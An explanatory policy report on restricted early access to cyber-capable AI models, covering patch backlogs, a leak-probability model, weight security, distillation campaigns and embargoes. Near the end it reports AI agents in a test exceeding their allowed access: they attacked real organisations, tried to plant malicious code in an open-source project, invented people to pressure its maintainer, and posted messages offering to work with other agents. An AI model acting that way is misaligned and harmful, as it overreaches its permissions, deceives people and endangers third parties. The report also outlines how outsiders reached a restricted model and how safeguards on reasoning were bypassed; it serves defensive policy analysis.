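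It may also help if whoever finds a bug offers a fix. Trail of Bits, a security firm, runs an open-source project that does this. By August it had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted 466 fixes, or 23% of the reports, and another 213 were waiting for a decision. The 23% is about twice the share on Anthropic's dashboard, but the comparison is loose because Trail of Bits worked with far fewer projects and its reports may have been older.

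Models can write some of these patches. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this and to check new code before release, which prevents flaws instead of adding to the backlog. But someone still has to review the patches. Stenberg writes that some of the patches that came with curl's reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems.

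Access still matters, because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, and a security team without special permission may get little help from them. It matters most to organisations that already have engineers and can test and ship patches. Giving the model to someone who only scans other people's code can make things worse for a while, because it lengthens the maintainers' queue and leaves more unpatched vulnerabilities to keep secret.

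### Do later recipients add less?

Adding recipients probably brings diminishing returns. A small number of organisations maintain the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and libraries that nearly everyone runs, and Anthropic admitted many of them at the start. The next organisation to be added probably maintains something that fewer people depend on. Recipients may also search the same code. If three large companies all scan the Linux kernel, the third will find some flaws that the other two have already reported.

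Anthropic's ledger has some evidence of this overlap. VulnCheck counted more than 1,650 findings marked as duplicates, about 4% of everything the models had found but over a fifth of the 7,349 findings Anthropic had entered in the ledger. Garrity had earlier found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. Some duplicates may be cases where Claude found the same bug twice, so the ledger doesn't show how often different searchers find the same bug. But it does suggest that another scan of popular open-source code is worth less than the first.

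But this reasoning applies only to code that many people can read. Nobody else could have searched Cloudflare's internal systems as thoroughly as Cloudflare did, and the same goes for a government's own software or the code in a power company's control equipment. A new recipient with such code has a new set of flaws to find, however many recipients came before it.

How much that is worth depends on who relies on the code and whether attackers can study it too. If a program runs only on its owner's servers, outsiders can probe it but can't take it apart. Industrial equipment is more exposed because attackers can buy it and examine the compiled software inside, and it stays in use for a long time. Ee and Kraprayoon would include hardware makers next if capacity allows, since processor flaws like Spectre and Meltdown can remain in working machines for decades. Hardware is slow to replace, so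 its makers need the time to prepare workarounds.

Anthropic justified its June expansion by saying that an attack on most of the newcomers could affect vast numbers of people. That also counts against a steep decline in what each added recipient contributes, but it measures the potential harm, not how much early access reduces the danger. The results published so far don't settle the question either, because the total of 129,000 combines old and new partners. A proper test would compare how many serious flaws each group fixed and how many people depend on the software.

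The defensive gain from each new recipient probably falls as access widens, but unevenly. The two-hundredth recipient could add more than the fiftieth if it makes equipment for water systems and has the staff to repair it. Another team scanning an open-source library that fifty teams already scan may add almost nothing.

### What small operators need

Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that access alone would much help hospitals, utilities and port authorities. They call these "trailing-edge organizations", which hold sensitive data or run critical systems but have long spent too little on security. Many have got by until now because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes attacks easy, that protection could disappear quickly.

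To use a powerful model, such an organisation needs people who can supervise it, connect it to old systems and tell when its advice would interrupt a service. Banks and technology companies compete for the same people and pay more, and training new ones takes years. Security companies have little reason to build products for a small, varied group of customers with tight budgets. Running the model is also expensive. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost for Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models, which might do well enough for much of this work.

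Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments first decide which services matter most, then pay for tools that fit them and send engineers to help install the tools. National laboratories could test the tools on "digital twins", detailed simulations of real control systems, where a mistake would do no harm. UPGRADE, a US programme run by the health research agency ARPA-H, already works along these lines and is putting more than $40 million into finding and patching flaws in hospital equipment. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* also proposes grants, training and technical assistance for local governments and infrastructure operators, along with security services that the government would provide directly.

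This is a reason to give small operators other help along with access. A large utility with its own security team might use direct access well. A small hospital probably needs other things more, and it may gain more if the companies that make its equipment have access and send it patches it can install safely. Anthropic is taking a similar approach by having security vendors build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

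### What open-source maintainers need

Maintainers can fix the code, and their fixes reach everyone who uses it, but many of them lack time. Leaving them out of these programmes doesn't spare them the work. Stenberg remarks that if curl hadn't asked Anthropic for its scans, other people with capable models would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

Anthropic's free scans, which curl signed up for, skip the outside review that slows Anthropic's other reports. Maintainers get findings sooner, but have to sort the serious flaws from the trivial ones themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This limit is sensible, but it excludes the overloaded projects that most need help. Even curl, which has an active team, still had 11 of the reported bugs to deal with nearly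 two weeks after the email with the findings arrived, and hadn't looked at 23 ordinary bugs that came with it. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Money could help, depending on what it pays for. In August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, on top of $4 million it had already donated to open-source security organisations. Some of the credits will go to groups that patch flaws in widely used projects, which should reduce maintainers' work. But many projects lack the time to review those patches, and credits can't pay a volunteer to do it.

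## How does the chance of a leak grow as recipients are added?

In the simplest model, a programme has n recipients, each with the same leak rate h, which is the chance per month that a recipient causes a leak if none has happened yet. Recipients leak independently, and the first leak ends the head start completely. Without a leak, the head start would last T months, until rival models catch up.

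A recipient with leak rate h gets through T months without a leak with probability exp(−hT), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The head start survives only if all n recipients avoid a leak. Since they are independent, their probabilities multiply to give exp(−hnT). The chance of at least one leak within T months is therefore:

1 − exp(−hnT)

The expected length of the window follows from the same expression. At any time t before T, the window is still open with probability exp(−hnt). Adding up these probabilities over the whole period, from 0 to T, gives the average number of months that defenders get:

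(1 − exp(−hnT)) / (hn)

The table shows the chance of a leak over six months with 50 and 200 recipients, roughly the size of Project Glasswing before and after June 2026. The two leak rates are illustrative and not based on measurements.

| Leak rate per recipient | Recipients | Chance of a leak within 6 months | Expected window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a month | 50 | 45% | 4.5 months |
| 0.2% a month | 200 | 91% | 2.3 months |
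| 0.02% a month | 50 | 6% | 5.8 months |
| 0.02% a month | 200 | 21% | 5.3 months |

The risk of a leak depends only on the product of h and n, so a developer that cuts the leak rate to a tenth can admit ten times as many recipients at the same risk. The effect of adding recipients also depends heavily on h. Going from 50 to 200 recipients shortens the expected window by more than two months at the higher rate, but by only about two weeks at the lower one.

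The expected loss from a leak can be smaller than the chance of a leak suggests. When the risk is low, a leak is about as likely to come late as early, so on average it shortens the window by half. With 50 recipients at the lower rate, a 6% chance of losing about three months gives an expected loss of roughly five days.

Each further recipient also shortens the expected window by less than the one before. At the higher rate, the first recipient shortens it by about a day and the 201st by about six hours, because an earlier recipient has probably leaked already.

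Many leaks would end only part of the head start, so one option is to count only serious leaks in h. If one leak in ten were serious, h would be a tenth of the rate for all leaks.

### Unequal and connected recipients

Recipients differ in how well they protect their accounts, but the formulas still work if the sum of their individual leak rates replaces hn. If 49 careful recipients each have a leak rate of 0.02% a month, the chance of a leak within six months is 5.7%. Adding one careless recipient with a rate of 2%, as much as 100 careful recipients combined, raises that chance to 16%.

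The number of recipients can be a poor guide to the risk of a leak. Giving direct access to hospitals and utilities with weak security would probably add more risk than their number suggests. Adding recipients also gives attackers more chances to find one with weak security.

Recipients often depend on the same suppliers too, so their failures aren't independent. Suppose each of 50 recipients has a leak rate of 0.2% a month, but half of that comes from a login service they all use. A break-in at the service is one event, so its 0.1% counts once, not 50 times. The total rate is then 5.1% a month, compared with 10% if the recipients were independent, and the chance of a leak within six months is 26% instead of 45%. But that one break-in could expose all 50 recipients at once. Treating connected recipients as independent therefore overstates how often leaks happen and understates how bad the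 worst one could be.

Attackers may also react to the size of the programme. If a few skilled groups with limited time make most of the serious attempts, 200 recipients won't face four times as many attempts as 50 would, and the risk will grow more slowly than in the simple model. But a large and famous programme could attract groups that would have ignored a small one. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

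### People, accounts and contractors

The number of people with access may be a better guide to the chance of a leak than the number of organisations. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the first group of Glasswing companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made it more likely that the wrong person would get in (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

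If leaks mostly start with individual people or logins, a company that gives access to 1,000 engineers may add far more risk than one that gives it to five. A programme could also become riskier without admitting new members if existing members keep creating accounts. A developer can see this growth in its own records, but the announced number of members doesn't reflect it.

Contractors are even easier to miss when counting recipients. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 did so partly through someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that person would not have been counted. One early leak also can't show which value of h is right, since even a low rate sometimes produces one.

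The chance of a leak depends on the type of access as well as the number of recipients. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied the outside evaluators who test AI models for developers. They consulted 39 experts and rated six types of access, from sending the model queries to inspecting its internal workings, against seven kinds of security risk. They list stolen credentials, accidental exposure and theft of the model as separate risks. Recipients in a defenders' programme mostly just send queries, so they should pose less risk of model theft than an evaluator with access to the weights, but their logins are still worth stealing.

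#### The developer's own risk

A programme with no recipients can still leak, because the developer has its own staff and suppliers. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts, according to Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. The intruders didn't need a recipient's login. They were three researchers in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They meant no harm, and Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme.

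To include this risk, let d be the monthly leak rate of the developer and its suppliers. The chance of a leak within T months becomes 1 − exp(−(d + hn)T). If d were 10% a month, the chance within six months would be 45% with no recipients, and adding 50 careful recipients at 0.02% each would raise it only to 48%. With a perfectly secure developer, the same 50 recipients would raise it from zero to 6%. Admitting recipients therefore adds less to the chance of a leak when the developer is insecure, although such a developer would gain more by fixing its own security first.

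### What exposed secrets suggest about the rate

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses nearly the same mathematics to estimate how long a large group can keep a secret, in order to test claims such as that NASA faked the Moon landings. In its model, N people know the secret, each has a small chance p of exposing it in a given year, and a single exposure ends the secrecy.

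The chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of N people exposes the secret in a year, and p is that chance for each person. When φ is small, it is close to pN, and the formula matches the one for recipients, with people in place of recipients. The two formulas differ for large groups because φ cannot exceed 1.

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that somebody eventually exposed, assuming the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then.

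| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

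The head counts are deliberately high. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people probably knew about the programme. Assuming that more people knew gives a lower value of p, which makes secrets look easier to keep. Grimes then used the lowest of the three values to test the conspiracy theories. Even with that value, a secret that needs constant upkeep could involve only about 2,500 people if the chance of exposure within five years was to stay below 5%.

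If 100 people at each recipient can use the model, the lowest and highest values of p correspond to leak rates of about 0.003% and 0.2% per recipient per month. With 50 recipients, the simple model gives a chance of a leak within six months of between about 1% and 45%. That range is too wide to help a developer decide whom to admit.

#### The correction and the critics

Grimes's paper originally contained an error that also matters for a programme that grows. For groups that shrink as their members die, Grimes put the changing size into a formula that works only for a constant one. In the resulting graphs, the chance that the secret had come out rose and later fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*.

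*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time as the group changes. The main conclusions stood because they were based on groups of constant size.

For early access, the corrected approach amounts to counting recipient-months. A programme with 50 recipients for two months and 200 for the next four has 900 recipient-months. At a leak rate of 0.2% per recipient per month, the chance of a leak is 83% and the expected window is 3.4 months. Using the final number of recipients for the whole period, which is in effect the mistake Grimes made, would give 91% and 2.3 months. Admitting recipients in stages therefore preserves some of the head start, though those admitted later get less time to use the model.

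Other critics objected to the data. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that Grimes had only three cases and guessed the head count for each. All three cases came from large American institutions, and none was a secret that people kept. Leaving out kept secrets makes exposure look more likely than it is, while the inflated head counts make it look less likely. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought the true rate of exposure was probably higher than the estimate.

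In the journal's online comments, Robbins complained about the three cases, and Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none. The economist Richard Tol then commented that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Tol's objection seems stronger for anyone who wants a numerical estimate, particularly since the highest of the three estimates is about 60 times the lowest. The general shape of the curve doesn't depend on these cases, because it follows from the assumption that people leak independently at a constant rate.

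#### Theft and carelessness

Even a reliable value of p would leave out much of the risk in an early-access programme. Grimes's 2016 model counts accidental leaks, as he repeats in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, but in all three of his cases an insider deliberately exposed something they thought was wrong. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders.

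Deliberate disclosure may well be rarer among defenders than in Grimes's cases, since most defenders presumably agree that unfixed flaws should stay secret. But a loyal employee can still expose secrets to theft by reusing a password, installing a malicious program or pasting a bug report into the wrong chat. How often this leads to a leak depends partly on how hard attackers try, and a model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities gives them a strong reason to try. A rate based on whistleblowers would therefore be too low for an early-access programme, unless the defenders' greater loyalty offset the added risk of theft.

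Theft is also harder to observe than whistleblowing, which is meant to reach the public. Thieves prefer to go unnoticed, so a count of known leaks will miss some thefts.

This limits what a developer can learn from a period with no detected leaks. Suppose the two leak rates in the first table seem equally likely when a programme with 200 recipients begins. If the developer would notice any leak, two months without one should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 67%. If it would miss most leaks, two months without detecting one is only weak evidence about the rate.

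### Weight leaks follow the places that store the weights

Recipients who use an API hold no copy of the weights, so the risk of a weight leak has to be calculated separately. If s sites each hold a copy and each has a monthly chance w of theft, the chance of a weight leak within T months is 1 − exp(−wsT), which doesn't depend on the number of API users.

Suppose the developer and three cloud companies each store the weights at one site, and w is 0.1% a month, again for illustration. The chance of a weight leak within six months is then 2.4%, whether 50 or 200 recipients use the API. If 20 government agencies also received copies to run in enclaves (closed networks of their own), s would rise to 24 and the chance to 13%. If instead 200 recipients all ran the model on their own machines, s would be 204 and the chance about 71%. An enclave may be much more secure than an ordinary company's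 network, but it still holds another copy that has to be protected. A cloud company that stores the weights in several data centres should count as several sites.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights explained why a developer can realistically keep the number of sites small. The files for leading models took up terabytes, so a thief would struggle to copy them unnoticed, whereas an engineer could memorize a model's basic design. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the weights directly, so RAND suggested putting the weights behind an interface that lets staff use them but resists copying.

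RAND's report drew on interviews with 32 experts. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises the report's 38 methods of attack, which fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and compromising credentials. RAND estimated which of five classes of attacker could carry out each method, and defined five matching security levels. It also counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, citing leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

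Giving even one outside user API access raises this risk because, as RAND noted, a model is harder to isolate if customers have to reach it online. Adding more users raises it only slightly further. The risk of distillation, which needs only the model's answers, depends instead on the number of accounts and how many queries each one is allowed.

#### What has followed RAND's report

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models might plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years. Researchers have since begun to turn RAND's highest level, Security Level 5, into detailed requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and national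 security leaders. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is intended to withstand even the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Under this standard, the network that holds the weights has no connection to outside networks. It can span several sites, but *Security Architecture*, the part of the standard that describes the network, requires every site to meet all the rules. This fits the arithmetic for unequal recipients, where one weak site can add more risk than many strong ones. The network is meant for developing a model and using it internally, so a developer couldn't simply connect it to the internet to give outside defenders access.

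Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts model weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Insights also exist in documents, messages and people's memories, and can escape through a conversation or a visible screen. The experts consulted for the report thought that even weak attackers could often get them by exploiting human and organisational failings.

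Details of an unfixed vulnerability are much more like an insight than like weights. A bug report is short, easy to understand and useful to anyone who reads it, and several people see it before there is a patch. The chance that a finding leaks should therefore grow with the number of people who know about the flaw, including maintainers who never had access to the model. The damage needn't grow as quickly. If each recipient has details of only the flaws in its own software, a leak from one exposes only those flaws.

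The leading developers still fall short of RAND's higher security levels. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that their protections may stop criminals but could fail against skilled state hackers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic objected to the assessments because RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using chains of new zero-days, as threats its safeguards could not handle.

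How much risk recipients add therefore depends on which attacker the developer is worried about. A state that can steal the weights from the developer may gain little from a recipient's login, however many recipients there are. A criminal gang that can't get past the developer's defences might still get in through a careless recipient, so the number of recipients and how careful they are matter much more.

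## What has gone wrong with restricted access so far?

The best-known leak of a restricted model in 2026 happened on the day Project Glasswing began, reportedly through one of Anthropic's contractors. Rival companies have copied AI models on a far larger scale, but the known cases involved generally available models.

### The Mythos Preview leak

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members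 use a private channel on the chat service Discord to gather information about unreleased AI models.

Anthropic confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of activity beyond that environment or of any effect on its core systems. It did not say when the access began or how the group got in. It also did not confirm that the access had happened, although the live demonstration makes that hard to doubt.

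Bloomberg reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group combined that person's access with an educated guess about where Anthropic had put the model online. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the guess drew on details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Mercor breach may therefore have helped the group reach the model.

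Bloomberg's source also said that the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, and the members reportedly said their motive was curiosity. If that is true, defenders lost very little. But Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, cites a TechCrunch report that the group had relied on the access of a contractor's employee whom Bloomberg interviewed. If that employee was the anonymous source, they had good reason to make the episode sound harmless. The group reportedly still had access when the story came out, so it could have spent about two weeks looking for vulnerabilities.

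Anthropic has apparently not published the outcome of its investigation. In April it was unclear which vendor was involved, and there is still no public account of what the group asked the model to do.

#### Does the leak count against adding defenders?

The contractor's job was to evaluate Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so it was a supplier to the developer, not a defender admitted to Glasswing. It would presumably have had the same access if Anthropic had admitted no defenders. This leak therefore counts toward d, the leak rate of the developer and its suppliers, not h, the recipients' rate, in the formula that separates the two risks.

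People have often read the case differently. David Lindner, the security chief who linked the risk to the number of people with access, told Fortune that this leak "was bound to happen". Lindner may be right about the general risk, but the reported route didn't involve any of the Glasswing companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random forum could get it. A capable state could plausibly do what the hobbyists did, but the leak didn't show that China had done so.

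The case is still somewhat relevant to recipients. A contractor, like a recipient, is an outside company whose staff hold logins, and an employee of either could share access. The launch of Glasswing may also have attracted the group's attention, though Fortune had already revealed that the model existed after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database. But any effect of the launch would probably have been much the same with 10 recipients as with 50. The vendor's name isn't public, so outsiders can't rule out that it was also a Glasswing member.

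The Glasswing leak also shows that a limited leak need not end defenders' head start. It happened less than a day after the head start began, but only a few outsiders gained access, which Anthropic could revoke, and defenders kept their advantage over everyone else. The political damage may have been greater, since The Next Web expected the leak to help officials who doubted that Anthropic could control its own tools.

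### Copying through false accounts

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, has been a much larger problem. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to these companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. The metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

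By September Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
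| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with requests from users of certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Had Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already captured, so that it could train on it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations to Claude |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up a reseller of US models through a shell company. The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Some of that increase may reflect better detection.

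Banning accounts slowed these companies only briefly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the same resellers seem to serve several companies.

OpenAI had a similar problem in July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), users tricked its models into writing out reasoning that the company normally keeps encrypted. OpenAI first saw a little suspicious activity on 1 July and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence of the link.

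The US government has made the accusation more broadly in the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory names six companies and says that distillation is the core of their development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations.

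All the attacks that Anthropic reported in September were on models it sold to the public, and it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Closing Glasswing would therefore not have stopped any of those attacks.

Distillation, or training one model on another's responses, could still shorten defenders' exclusive window by helping rivals catch up. In June, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to two US senators with an earlier count of Alibaba's activity, 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). According to Lawfare, Anthropic warned in the letter that such copying would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber skills. Anthropic has a commercial interest in persuading lawmakers of this, but it also reports experiments in which distillation helped a model gain dangerous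 cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about security.

### Are admitted recipients a better source for copying?

A recipient's account would probably be better than a public one for copying the skills that safeguards block in the public version. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered too much. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A company that chooses models for their weaker safeguards would presumably value a login to Glasswing or Daybreak Red.

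Public accounts seem to be enough for copying a model's general ability. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) examines what happens when an attacker distills a model and then trains the copy further with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. After this extra training, simple attacks using data that is easy to get from current APIs improved the copy's reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that extract the original model's full hidden reasoning.

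However, OpenAI found that models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than models trained on summaries (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning afterwards, which may explain the different result. Either way, permission to do more cyber work doesn't necessarily let a recipient see the model's full reasoning, so the advantage of exact reasoning need not make a recipient's account more valuable.

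Copying a model through a recipient's account would also show up on the recipient's bill. At Glasswing's original price of $125 per million output tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $125,000, which a small recipient would notice. But an attacker may not need that many. Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it did not say how few.

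When a programme admits many people, an attacker can also get in by applying to join instead of stealing a login. In February Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups.

Even an honest recipient could accidentally leak a restricted model's outputs. SenseTime's transcripts came from people who had used Claude through other companies' applications and routing services, which saved the conversations and sold them. A recipient who connects a restricted model to an outside tool runs a similar risk.

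So far, companies that want to copy Claude have been able to use strong public models. If Anthropic's pause on general release lasts and vetted users get the newest models in the meantime, companies will be able to copy those models only through vetted users' accounts. That could make these users much more attractive targets.

### When a tester's agent attacks outsiders

People with authorised access can also cause harm without leaking anything. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

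AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It has found no resulting harm.

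*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called the model's behaviour severe. Anthropic had also found four cases of its own, all in tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as bad.

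The rate of 10 in 122 runs is a poor guide to how often this would happen among defenders. Some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Some of the instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. But defenders with the highest levels of access also run these models with fewer restrictions, sometimes against live systems, and each such defender adds some chance of a similar accident.

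This kind of accident doesn't end the exclusive window, because no outsider gets to use the model. An exception would be an agent that posted details of an unfixed flaw online, which would be a finding leak. This is plausible, because one of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents.

### Has anyone broken into a recipient?

None of the failures described here is known to have begun with an account that Anthropic or OpenAI gave a defender. Anthropic's September report, which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That is mildly reassuring about Glasswing, but the report doesn't cover OpenAI's programmes, and a break-in at a recipient might stay hidden for several reasons.

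The developer may not notice unauthorised use of its models. The Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks, and Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that it may have learned of this from journalists. In another case in the September report, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, obtained API keys for AI services from their victims' software suppliers. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Misuse of a defender's account could be even harder to spot, because the developer expects requests for exploits from that account.

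An intruder who only copies a recipient's list of unfixed flaws leaves no trace in the AI developer's logs. The recipient might not realise the list was taken, or might prefer not to say so. Anthropic has not named most of Glasswing's members, so an unnamed member could announce a break-in without outsiders connecting it to the programme.

In the simple model, a record with no known leaks is much weaker evidence of a low leak rate if most leaks never come to light. Suppose again that monthly leak rates of 0.2% and 0.02% per recipient seemed equally likely at the start, and that no recipient's leak came to light in the roughly 900 recipient-months before Glasswing became part of the larger programme in October. The probability of the lower rate would rise from 50% to 83% if every leak came to light, but only to 58% if one in five did.

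## What happens when vulnerability findings are shared more widely?

The vulnerabilities that a restricted model finds can leak even if the model itself doesn't. Someone has to tell maintainers about a flaw before they can fix it, and the maintainers often have to tell the companies that distribute their software. Anyone who hears about the flaw can leak it. Software makers had to decide how widely to share such findings long before AI models could find flaws, so their record of leaks is much longer than that of the early-access programmes of 2026.

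### How an embargo works and how it breaks

An embargo is an agreement to keep a vulnerability secret until a set date so that people can prepare fixes. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who write and test a patch. The maintainers give the patch early to any companies that distribute the software or build products on it, and everyone publishes on the same day. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so a company that published first would protect its own customers but expose those of other companies.

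A member can break an embargo by leaking the details, deliberately or by accident, or by releasing its own fix early. Attackers can also learn about a flaw even when every member keeps the embargo, because open-source developers usually work in public and the fix itself can reveal the flaw. A participant on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, warned that some attackers can infer vulnerabilities from public changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. If distributors hold back their updates until an embargo ends, most Linux users stay exposed until then.

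*PHP2Shell*, a post by Fastly, which delivers and protects web traffic, warns that defensive measures can themselves expose a vulnerability if companies deploy them too soon. For example, if a firewall starts blocking one unusual kind of request, an attacker who tests it can work out what the flaw might involve.

An outsider may also find the same flaw independently, which no agreement among members can prevent. In the simple model of leaks, rediscovery, like the developer's own leak rate, d, adds the same risk whether 20 or 200 organisations know the secret. Rediscovery should become more common as capable models spread, and keeping the group small will then protect a secret less.

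### The Microsoft Active Protections Program

Microsoft publishes most of its security patches on one Tuesday each month. By 2008, attackers had learned to use those patches to write exploits, sometimes within hours of their release (Microsoft, 2008). That year, the company announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives makers of security products details of the flaws before the patches come out. Their products can then block attacks on machines whose owners have not yet installed the patches.

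MAPP began in October 2008 and had 65 members by July 2010. Microsoft (2010) expected the members' products to protect hundreds of millions of people. Members must sign a non-disclosure agreement, build their own protections from the information and not sell attack tools. They must also report which flaws they built protections for 30 days after each release. A member that contributes too little can lose its place.

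#### The 2012 leak

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later, code that could crash an unpatched machine was public. According to Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012), details in the code appeared to match information the company had shared with MAPP members.

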